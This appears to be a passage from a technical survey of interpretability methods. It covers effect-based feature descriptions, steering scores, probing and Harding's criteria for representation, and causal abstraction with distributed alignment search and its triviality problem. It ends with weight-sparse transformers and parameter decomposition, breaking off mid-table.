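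*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares these labels with descriptions based on effects, which are produced in two ways. *Vocabulary projection* multiplies the entry's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores. This shows which tokens the direction would favor if it went straight to the output. *Token change* fixes the entry at a high value while the model processes random texts, and records which token scores change most. In both cases, a language model turns the resulting list of tokens into a description.

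They then tested each description in two ways. To test the described causes, they had a language model write five sentences that should activate the entry if the description was right and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced the higher average activation. To test the described effects, they had the model under study generate text while they amplified the entry, and then while they amplified each of two random entries. A judge model had to pick the set of texts that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

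The study covered about 12,000 neurons and dictionary entries in four language models. Labels from top-activating texts did better on the test of causes, and descriptions based on effects did better on the test of effects, often by a wide margin (up to 15 to 30 percentage points). Combining all three sources generally gave the best results on both tests. Vocabulary projection, which does not amplify the entry, also outperformed the labels on the test of effects, so the advantage of effect-based descriptions probably does not come only from the amplification that token change shares with the test.

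A label can miss an entry's effect on the output. One entry, for example, is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these facts suggest that it promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the label with the description based on effects in a sample of 100 entries and judged the two similar in 41 cases. In 23 they described complementary aspects of the entry, in another 23 the description based on effects was a more general version of the label, and in 13 they had no clear relation. The sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among entries in general.

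The study also shows why a role should specify a range of inputs. Researchers call an entry "dead" if no text in their dataset activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead entries and wrote new inputs based on the tokens each entry seemed to promote or suppress. These inputs activated 62% of the dead entries from the residual stream but only 9% of those from MLP layers.

A label can thus be accurate about what activates an entry and still be a poor guide for *steering*, which means changing a model's output by amplifying an internal state. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each entry two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that vocabulary projection ranks highest for that entry. The *input score* is the fraction of the entry's top-activating tokens that are on this list. The *output score* measures how much amplifying the entry raises the probability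 of the leading token on the list after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

Of 100 entries sampled from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores near zero, and in the last third it was the other way round. One early entry was active on the word "primary" (input score 0.82), but amplifying it strongly only made the model repeat "school". A later entry for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

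In the middle layers, both scores were low. Those entries could still have a role, because both scores concern tokens, whereas the causes and effects of a middle-layer state may be mostly other internal states, as they are for a curve detector.

To test whether the output score predicts successful steering, Arad and colleagues counted how often tokens from an entry's list appeared in short texts the model generated under steering. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all entries and 1.1 to 1.4 for entries with output scores of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no such improvement. The result follows partly from how the two measures are defined, because both depend on whether amplifying an entry promotes tokens from its list.

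AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test, since it rates whether the text expresses a given concept, is fluent and follows the instructions. The scores below are for two layers of Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary entries, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Dictionary entries, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
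| Only entries with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain from filtering, but they compare their filtered scores with AxBench's original ones. Filtering improved the score over their own rerun by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. The filtered average also covers fewer concepts, because AxBench pairs each concept with one entry. Selecting entries by their effects helps, but less than the reported gain implies, and prompting the model still worked about twice as well.

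Researchers can also select entries whose activations correlate with the behavior they want to produce. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested this with several steering methods and tasks and found that the entries with the highest correlations were not the best choice.

### Decodable information and Harding's conditions

Unlike a label, a probe starts from a property rather than an internal state. In principle, a probe of a whole layer is almost guaranteed to succeed, so decodability is a weak standard. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a language model's vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. They cannot contain more because the model computes them from the sentence, and they do not contain less if different sentences always produce different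 vectors.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes a more demanding standard. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

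Harding regards these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as strict necessary and sufficient conditions, and describes how to test each one.

A successful probe establishes information. Let Z be the property, h the activations and L the probe's average error on new inputs (its cross-entropy loss). H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before we see the activations, and I(Z; h) is the amount by which seeing them reduces it. Then

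I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L.

If half the sentences have a singular subject and half a plural one, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with a loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about grammatical number.

Testing whether a model uses information about a property requires an intervention that removes that information and leaves other information nearly unchanged. We do not know how the later layers decode the property, so Harding requires the intervention to make every plausible probe for it less certain. The output must then get worse in the way we would expect from losing that information. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If removing the information about number changes this to 50% each, that is evidence that the model uses it. If the model instead switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its performance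 may have dropped, but it still predicts a singular verb.

A researcher tests for misrepresentation by looking at the system's mistakes. Harding imagines a model that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, supposedly because some internal state represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing that state to the value for a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

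A causal role meets the first two conditions. If a property reliably causes a state, the state carries information about the property, and the state's effects show how the network uses that information, as long as they include effects on the task. But causes and effects alone do not meet the third condition. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) illustrate the problem with a frog whose neural state is usually caused by flies but occasionally by bees. If the state stands for whatever causes it, it stands for "fly or bee" and is never wrong. To call the response to a bee an error, we need a standard for what the state is supposed to detect.

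Many philosophers take this standard from the state's history of selection, which for a neural network means training. But what training selected a part to do is a fact about the past, so it differs from the part's causal role. The hand-set curve neurons respond to drawn curves much as the trained ones do, although no training produced them. Their designers' intentions might supply a standard instead. The history may also not give a single answer, since, as Harding notes, language models are trained in several stages with different objectives.

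The error tolerated in a role is also a standard, but one that the researcher chose. If a curve detector responds strongly to an image without curves, it departs from the role as written. Whether it also misrepresents the image depends on one's theory of representation. Some philosophers leave misrepresentation out of their criteria. *Representation in large language models* (2025) does so on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats a misrepresentation condition as redundant for its purposes. In functional reduction, a researcher can find what fills a causal role and explain how it does so without deciding whether it is a representation.

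### The circularity objection

Defining features by their effects invites an old objection. If we define the curve feature as whatever activates the circle units, and then say that the circle units are active because the curve feature is present, we seem to have said only that whatever activates the circle units has activated them. In *Functionalism and The Independence Problems*, Bradley (2012) discusses the same worry about pain, defined for simplicity as the property that causes wincing, and distinguishes three complaints.

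One metaphysical objection is that defining a feature by its causal role conflicts with Hume's view that there are no necessary connections between distinct things. If pain is by definition what causes wincing, then pain and wincing are necessarily connected. Bradley accepts the conflict but doesn't think it is a serious problem, because other laws of nature can still be contingent. In a neural network, we can avoid the conflict by adopting Kim's view that the feature is identical to its realizer, because the core realizer's effects depend on the outgoing weights and so are not necessary.

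Another complaint is that "pain causes wincing" becomes true by definition, although we should not be able to discover laws of nature by consulting definitions. Bradley answers with a technique from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which splits the claim in two. For the curve feature, the two parts would be:

1. There is an internal state that activates the circle units.
2. If there is such a state, the curve feature activates the circle units.

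Only the second is true by definition. The first could be false, and it takes an examination of the network to establish it.

Ned Block had argued that a definition of this sort makes a causal connection redundant. If "dormitive" means "having a property that causes sleep", the meaning of the word already explains why taking a dormitive pill involves sleep, so there is no reason to suppose that there is a causal connection as well. Bradley replies that because the definition mentions causing sleep, nothing can satisfy it without being a cause of sleep. The connection by definition is between words, so it doesn't rule out a causal connection between properties.

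The remaining complaint, that such explanations are empty, is the most relevant to interpretability. Bradley concedes that they are incomplete but argues that they still rule out alternatives. If someone winces because of pain, the cause was an internal state that regularly produces wincing, rather than a freak firing of nerves or a mad scientist controlling the person's muscles. Likewise, if we explain a circle unit's activity by the curve feature, we rule out, for example, that the unit was responding only to color. We also learn from such an explanation where to look for the details.

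Pain also has many more causes and effects than the toy definition includes, and the more of them a definition contains, the less trivial it is to cite pain as an explanation. So the objection's strength depends on how detailed the role is. If we define a "refusal feature" only as whatever makes a model refuse requests, then citing it to explain a refusal tells us little more than that something inside the model caused it. If the role includes more causes and effects, a researcher can use some of them to find the state and others to test it. Olah and colleagues could identify curve detectors by the images that activated them, without looking at any later unit. They therefore learned something new about the network when they found that these detectors help to activate the circle units.

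## Testing whether an internal state occupies the role

Once a researcher has specified a role, they can test a candidate state by changing it and checking whether the rest of the network responds as the role requires. For the small equality network, one interchange intervention and some algebra were enough. For trained networks, researchers often use *causal abstraction*, a formal relation between the network and a much simpler model that has the causes and effects named in the role.

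### Running and translating

A *causal model* consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from those of other variables. Running the model means setting the inputs and computing the remaining variables in order. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. A neural network is a causal model in which the neurons are the variables and the weights and ReLU define the rules.

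For the task with two pairs of objects, the simple model has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, and three other variables. E₁ is 1 if x₁ = x₂ and 0 otherwise, E₂ does the same for x₃ and x₄, and C is 1 if E₁ = E₂. E₁'s place in this model is the role of registering whether the first pair matches.

To compare the network with the simple model, Geiger, Harding and Icard assign each variable of the simple model a set of neurons, using no neuron twice and leaving some unused. A function then converts the values of those neurons into the value of the variable. E₁ gets h₁ and h₂, and equals 1 when the two have the same value. C gets the output y, and equals 1 when y is 0. The simple model S is a *constructive abstraction* of the network N if, for every intervention i that these functions can translate,

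τ(Run(N with i)) = Run(S with ω(i))

Here τ translates states of the network into states of the simple model, and ω does the same for interventions. Running the intervened network and translating the result must give the same state as running the simple model with the matching intervention. For example, the earlier intervention on (0, 0, 1, 1), which set h₁ to 1 and h₂ to 0, gave an output of 0.01, which translates to C = 0. In the simple model, the matching intervention sets E₁ to 0 and E₂ is 1, so C is also 0. The equation covers every variable, so E₂ must also be the same on both sides. It is, because h₁ and h₂ do not affect h₃ and h₄.

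A looser definition requires only that some pair τ and ω satisfies the equation. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, meeting this definition would show that the two models agree under interventions, but not where in the network each variable is. For functional reduction, location matters most, because the neurons assigned to E₁ are the proposed realizer.

### Interchange-intervention accuracy

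Trained networks rarely give each variable its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with a two-neuron network that computes whether both of its inputs are true (1) rather than false (0):

H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
O = H₁ + H₂ − 1.8

The answer is "true" if O is above zero, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The simple model has two inner variables, V₁ and V₂, which copy x₁ and x₂, and its output is "V₁ and V₂". Does H₁ occupy the role of V₁? We can run the network on the base (0, 1) and replace H₁ with its value on each possible source:

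| Source | New H₁ | H₂ | O | Network | Simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.94 | −0.86 | false | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.08 | true | true |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | false | true |

*Interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the proportion of such pairs on which the network's output, once translated, matches the simple model's. Here it is 3 out of 4, or 75%. If we include the other three bases, it is 15 out of 16, or 94%, so H₁ occupies the role only approximately. To judge how good an IIA is, we need to compare it with the score that guessing would achieve. The simple model's answer is "true" for only 4 of the 16 pairs, so a state whose replacement always led to "false" would already score 75%.

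The network gives the right answer on every input, and the mismatch comes only from the coordinates. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the weights rotate the inputs by 20°. Rotating (H₁, H₂) back gives coordinates Y₁ and Y₂, which equal x₁ and x₂. If we interchange Y₁ instead of H₁, all 16 pairs match. For instance, on the base (0, 1) with the source (1, 1), Y₁ changes from 0 to 1 and Y₂ stays at 1. Rotating forward again changes both neurons, giving H₁ = 0.60 and H₂ = 1.28, so O is 0.08.

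Geiger, Harding and Icard call a reversible change of coordinates like this one a *translation*. The simple model is an *abstraction under translation* if it is a constructive abstraction of the network after a translation. To turn network states into values of the simple model's variables, the alignment map then first applies the change of coordinates.

### Distributed alignment search

In a large network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which finds it by gradient descent, the method of small successive adjustments that also trains networks. The search runs as follows:

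1. The researcher chooses a simple model, a variable V in it, a place in the network (such as the residual stream at one layer and token position), and a number of dimensions k.
2. The search starts from k random perpendicular directions of length 1, which form the rows of a matrix Q.
3. For a base and a source input, the simple model supplies the target: its output on the base when V has its value from the source.
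4. The network runs on both inputs. In the base's activation vector, the part that lies along the k directions gives way to the corresponding part of the source's vector: h_new = h_base − QᵀQh_base + QᵀQh_source.
5. The network completes its computation from h_new. The search adjusts Q so that the target output becomes more probable, while the network's weights stay fixed.
6. After many such pairs, the researcher measures the IIA on new ones.

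For V₁ in the two-neuron network, k is 1 and the search should find the direction (0.94, 0.34), because 0.94H₁ + 0.34H₂ = x₁. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a later version, Boundless DAS, which also learns the number of dimensions.

Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the task with two pairs and applied DAS to it. No grouping of its neurons matched the simple model, but after a rotation the IIA was 100%. In a second experiment, a language model classified whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, as with "dog" and "mammal". The simple model for this task had one inner variable, for whether the differing word in the first sentence implies the one in the second. Using DAS, they again found a state with an IIA of 100%.

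Yet the two perfect scores mean different things. In the language model, Geiger and colleagues could split the state into separate representations of the two words. Swapping in both words from the source has the same effect as swapping in the relation between them, so the state passed the test although it contained only the words. They could not split the equality network's state into representations of the individual objects. A perfect score for V therefore shows that a state determines V and that the output depends on it in the right way, but not whether the network has already computed V at that point or does so later.

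### The triviality theorem

A rotation is a modest change of coordinates, but the definition of a translation permits any reversible function. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small circuit that shows how much this allows. It solves the two-pair task. One part, D₁, checks whether the first pair matches. Another, D₂, computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies D₂. D₁ influences nothing, like the idle neuron A′ in the match detector.

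Even so, a reversible translation turns this circuit into the simple model. We set E₁ equal to D₁ and let E₂ be 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. E₂ then correctly records whether the second pair matches on every input, because if the pairs agree, the second pair matches exactly when the first does, and if they disagree, it matches exactly when the first doesn't. Suppose the base is (0, 0, 1, 1), where D₁ and D₂ are both 1, and the source is (1, 0, 1, 1), where E₁ is 0. The intervention sets E₁ to 0 and keeps E₂ at 1. Translating back makes both D₁ and D₂ 0, so the output is 0, as the simple model predicts. But the output changed only because the translation changed D₂, which holds the answer, and the change to D₁ had no effect on it.

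Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that something similar is possible almost everywhere. They take an algorithm in the form of a causal model and a network, and make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove this for transformers with random weights (with probability 1, and ignoring rounding). In a small trained network, they found no two inputs with the same activations among 1.28 million.
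3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that would produce it without a tie. Language models with large vocabularies can violate this, though apparently they seldom do.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in an order that respects the order of the computation, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task, so its answers match the algorithm's on every input.

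If the alignment map may apply any reversible function to each layer, some map makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network that matches it perfectly under every interchange intervention. The theorem's fifth assumption limits this result to algorithms that give the same answers as the network, so the popular summary that any network can be mapped to any algorithm is too broad. But a task usually has many algorithms that give the same answers, and if they all pass the test, passing does not show which one the network uses.

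The proof constructs the map layer by layer. The second assumption allows the map to give each activation vector new coordinates, each of which is a code number for the input that produced the vector. Each coordinate alone therefore determines the value of every variable in the algorithm. An interchange intervention then creates a mixed vector, with the source's code in one coordinate and the base's code in the others. No input produces such a vector, so the proof can map it back to any activation vector not already in use. It uses one from which the remaining layers produce the algorithm's output for this mixture, so the map in effect contains a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The third assumption guarantees that such activation vectors exist, and there are enough of them for every mixture because a network's output changes continuously with its activations.

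Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already argued that, on a simple account of what it is to carry out a computation, nearly any physical system carries out nearly any computation. A common response was to require that the system also have the right causes and effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the new theorem as a stronger version of the old argument because it holds even when this requirement is met.

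### Linear and non-linear maps in experiments

A map that exists in principle might be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of alignment map. The first assigned variables to sets of neurons, the second applied a linear transformation, as DAS does, and the third applied a reversible neural network, which can represent complicated non-linear functions.

They first tested a network with three layers of 16 neurons on the task with two pairs. For the algorithm that checks each pair separately, linear maps worked well in the early layers and much worse in the third. With non-linear maps, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer. In a network with random weights, which had not learned the task, the most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

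For one algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer directly, the IIA stayed near 50% with every map they tried. The theorem implies that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues suspected that their reversible network was too small to represent it. When they trained on only 1,000 examples instead of 1.28 million, the IIA on those examples rose above 99%, which supports this explanation.

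They also tested language models from the Pythia series on indirect object identification. In this task, a model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, here Juana. The algorithm had one inner variable, the order of the names. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with models that had random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The maps also aligned it, though less accurately, with fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task. A model that cannot do the task does not contain a solution to it, so the right answers after an intervention must have come largely from the map.

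The most telling experiment, by Sutter and colleagues, used networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to decide whether "P and Q, or Q and R" is true, where P, Q and R each state that two objects are equal. One algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and R" and then checks whether either is true. The other computes Q and "P or R" and then checks whether both are true. The two always give the same answer. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use each algorithm, then tested every network for both. With linear maps, the algorithm a network had been trained to use got a perfect score and the other scored clearly lower. With non-linear maps, the difference nearly disappeared.

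| Test | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to use "P and Q", "Q and R"; tested for the rival | about 75% | almost perfect |
| Network trained to use the rival; tested for "P and Q", "Q and R" | about 65% | perfect |
| Largest Pythia model, over the course of training | rises roughly with the model's accuracy | near-perfect from the start |
| The same model with random weights, new names | no alignment found | no alignment found |
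| The same model fully trained, new names | fairly high | perfect |

The last two tests used sentences with names that did not appear in the map's training sentences. The map for the random model failed on these tests, so its earlier success had depended on familiar names.

### Restricting the maps or demanding predictions

One way to avoid triviality is to allow only linear maps. In these experiments, linear maps distinguished the right algorithm from the wrong one and did not find a solution long before the model could do the task. Linear maps also suit the way networks compute, since a single neuron can pick out a direction but not an arbitrary curved region. Many common methods already have this restriction. As *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) notes, sparse autoencoders and rotation-based DAS both compute a feature's value by projecting activations onto a line.

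But the definition of causal abstraction does not require linear maps, and some networks encode variables non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks (which process a sequence one item at a time) that store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length. A linear map would miss the position. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear realizer in a large pretrained language model, though the prevalence of linear methods may partly explain why. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because linear maps may miss real structure, unrestricted maps find structure everywhere, and no principled way exists to decide how complex a map should be. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the names task, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task.

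Geiger, Harding and Icard instead accept that a network implements every algorithm that some translation matches to it, because such a translation lets a researcher control the network in exactly the ways the algorithm describes. But they deny that every such match explains the network's behavior. A good explanation should predict what the network will do on untested inputs. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by checking each pair for a match, we expect the child to manage pairs of arrows too. We would have no reason to expect this if the child relied on a lookup table of known cases.

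This demand needs to be fairly strict. Testing on new inputs from the training distribution did not expose the non-linear maps that credited networks with the wrong algorithm. In the experiment with the random Pythia model, changing the names did expose a map that had no basis in the network, but the experiment did not test whether such a change can distinguish between two algorithms in a trained network.

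Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether states located by their causal role help predict behavior in unfamiliar conditions. In one task, a language model must say whether an item's price lies between two others. The researchers used DAS to locate the relevant states on ordinary prompts, with prices in dollars. They then changed details that should not matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. These changes made the model less accurate, and the researchers tried to predict which answers would be correct.

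Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, copies the located state from the new prompt into several familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the model now repeats the answer it gave to the new prompt, that answer probably depends on the usual mechanism, and the method predicts that it is correct. If not, the model probably reached the original answer in some other way. A second method, *value probing*, predicts correctness from how clearly the state falls on one side of the boundary between two values of the variable.

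Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence and with probes of activations chosen without regard to their causal role. They scored each method by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. On familiar inputs, the new methods were about as good as confidence or slightly better. On unfamiliar inputs, counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC-ROC across five tasks by 13.84% over the earlier methods. This is good evidence that states with the right causal role are useful for prediction, but only indirect evidence against unrestricted maps, because the study did not include any.

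### Two inputs that are always equal

A simple map can also mislead if the inputs are too uniform. The post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* presents a case in which two inputs always have the same value. In a minimal version, the inputs x₁ and x₂ are either both 0 or both 1. An internal state a copies x₁, the output y copies a, and x₂ has no effect.

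Suppose a researcher proposes a simple model with one input u, an inner variable v that copies u, and an output w that copies v. The researcher matches v with a and w with y, but mistakenly matches u with x₂. The interventions on the inner variable give these results:

| Input | Intervention | Network's y | Simple model's w |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | set a and v to 1 | 1 | 1 |
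| (1, 1) | none | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | set a and v to 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every test succeeds, even though x₂ causes the state in the simple model and has no influence on it in the network. The input (0, 1) would reveal the error, since the network outputs 0 and the simple model outputs 1, but that input never occurs. The researcher has correctly identified the state and its effects but is wrong about its causes.

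The post's author considers this a fundamental limitation of causal abstraction as an account of mechanisms. One commenter replied that networks often learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs and fail on contrived ones, so we should accept explanations that hold only within a range. Such an explanation should state its conditions, and here the condition is x₁ = x₂. The post's author answered that adding this condition would make the simple model's predictions correct without making it a good explanation of how the network works on those inputs. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) similarly defines an abstraction as holding only relative to a stated set of environments and interventions.

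Both are right because they serve different purposes. Stating the condition lets people who use the simple model know not to apply it to (0, 1). But functional reduction requires the actual causes of the state, and x₂ is not one of them even when x₁ and x₂ are equal. The condition does at least show where the tests could not distinguish two candidate causes.

Something similar can happen in a trained network. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to evaluate "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each o indicates whether two tokens are the same or different. They used DAS to look for states that carry the final answer. They found one at the end of the text, as expected, and an earlier one with an IIA of about 78%.

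To find out what the earlier state was, Li and colleagues sorted the inputs into groups. They checked whether swapping the state between each pair of inputs, in both directions, gave the predicted answers, then searched for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs passed. One group consisted mostly of inputs on which "o₁ and o₂" was false. On those inputs, the answer is simply o₃, so if they had tested only such inputs, a state that tracks only o₃ would have scored near-perfectly and they would have wrongly concluded that it tracked the whole answer. The pattern of failures across all the inputs suggested that their simple model lacked a variable for "o₁ and o₂". When they added that variable, DAS found a state that matched it almost perfectly.

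In the puzzle, inspecting the weights would settle the question, because the weight from x₁ to a is 1 and the weight from x₂ is 0. Interchange interventions do not reveal this. DAS holds the weights fixed and returns a set of directions at one place in the network. These directions are a candidate for the core realizer, but DAS does not identify the weights that produce the state or those through which the state affects the output. In the language model that compared "dog" with "mammal", the state passed with a perfect score, but later weights computed the relation between the words. To find the total realizer, a researcher has to trace the state back to the weights that produce it and forward to the weights that use it.

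## Locating the weights that realize the role

### Why a direction is only part of the realizer

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker introduced the distinction between core and total realizers of mental states in 1981. If C-fiber stimulation fills the role of pain in humans, it is only the core realizer, because stimulating C-fibers in a laboratory dish would not cause wincing.

A reductionist could identify pain with either the core or the total realizer. Pober (2022) chooses the core realizer in *Reduce Them All*, using video displays as an example. Cathode-ray tubes and liquid-crystal screens work by different mechanisms, but both contain parts that light up pixels. If we identify a display with those parts, we can reduce both kinds of display to one kind of physical thing. The choice between core and total realizer affects what we count as the feature, but we have to explain the same things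 either way.

In a neural network, the candidate for the core realizer is often a direction. Let d be such a direction, with length 1, and let h be the activation vector, so that the strength of the state is f = d·h. Suppose that a matrix W produced h from earlier activations x, and that a later matrix W′ multiplies h. Then

f = d·(Wx) = (Wᵀd)·x  and the state contributes f × (W′d) to the next result.

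Wᵀd therefore determines which earlier activations raise f, and f's later effects depend on W′d. The direction d alone determines neither. For example, if d is (1, 0), Wᵀd is the first row of W. If that row is (1, −1), f is the difference x₁ − x₂, but if it is (1, 1), f is the sum x₁ + x₂.

Taken literally, the total realizer would often be almost the whole network. In an ordinary trained network nearly every weight is nonzero, so nearly every earlier neuron affects f at least slightly, and f affects nearly every later neuron at least slightly. To locate the weights that realize a role, a researcher has to show that most of the other weights make little difference to that role. Researchers have tried replacing layers with simpler substitutes, training networks with few nonzero weights, and splitting the weights of ordinary networks into parts.

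### Simpler substitutes for layers

A *transcoder* is an auxiliary network that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. It has many more units than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active on any one input. Researchers replace the MLP layers with transcoders and trace how much each active unit contributes to later units and to the model's output. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, note that this method has yielded circuits for a variety of behaviors in production models, though it does not fully explain which positions attention heads attend to.

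The connections in such a circuit are the transcoders' weights, so at best they resemble the network's own. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested this resemblance by replacing all four MLP layers of a small language model. They measured the increase in the model's *loss*, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token. A faithful substitute should work about equally well on inputs from the original network and on the slightly wrong inputs produced by other substitutes.

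The transcoders that Bushnaq and colleagues trained to reproduce the model's final output failed this test. Those trained on the original network's activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested on such activations, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when each received the output of the substitutes before it. Those trained on the substitutes' output did well on it and badly on the original activations. The researchers concluded that these transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors. Transcoders trained one layer at a time varied less between conditions. Each raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when it was the only substitute, and all four together raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. A transcoder can still be a useful guide to which features a network tracks, but to learn which weights realize them, we have to examine the network itself.

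### Networks with few nonzero weights

If most weights are zero, the connections into and out of a state are few enough to list. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained sparse transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

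They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible next tokens each, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 (about 86% probability for the right answer) with every other part of the network held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with ordinary nonzero weights) that predicted Python code equally well. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely impaired performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient for the tasks.

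The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (single neurons, or single channels of the residual stream or of an attention head) and nine connecting weights. In the first layer, one neuron is positive for both types of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark. The core realizer of the feature "the string opened with a double quotation mark" is therefore the second neuron's activation, and nearly all of the total realizer fits on one diagram.

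Few circuits are this tidy. Even here, the two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine, and some nodes also respond to things outside the task. In the circuit that tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, the channels have 100 connections. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

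Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. If the total number of weights stays fixed, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Adding weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They doubt that sparse models will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones.

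A sparse model also has its own weights, so finding a circuit in it does not show what realizes the feature in another existing network. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model together with *bridges*, simple maps that convert its activations into those of a given dense model and back. They changed a channel in the sparse model that tracks the type of quotation mark, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. These results identify directions in the dense model that have the right effects, which makes them candidates for core realizers, but the bridge does not identify the dense weights that give those directions their role.

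### Splitting weights into rank-one parts

Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary network after training. It rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices and then asks which of them the network needs on each input:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term UVᵀ is a *subcomponent*, a rank-one matrix made from two vectors, and Δ is whatever the other terms leave out. To see what a subcomponent does, multiply it by an activation vector x:

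UVᵀx = (V·x)U

The subcomponent computes V·x, which is how far x points along V, and adds that multiple of U to the result. V·x is an activation, so it may serve as a core realizer. U and V are weights. V determines what activates the subcomponent and U determines what it contributes, so together they supply some of the causes and effects that a bare direction lacks.

The sum may have more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, which matters for features in superposition. Recall the three features stored as arrows 120° apart in a plane. The matrix that stores them has one arrow in each column:

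| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
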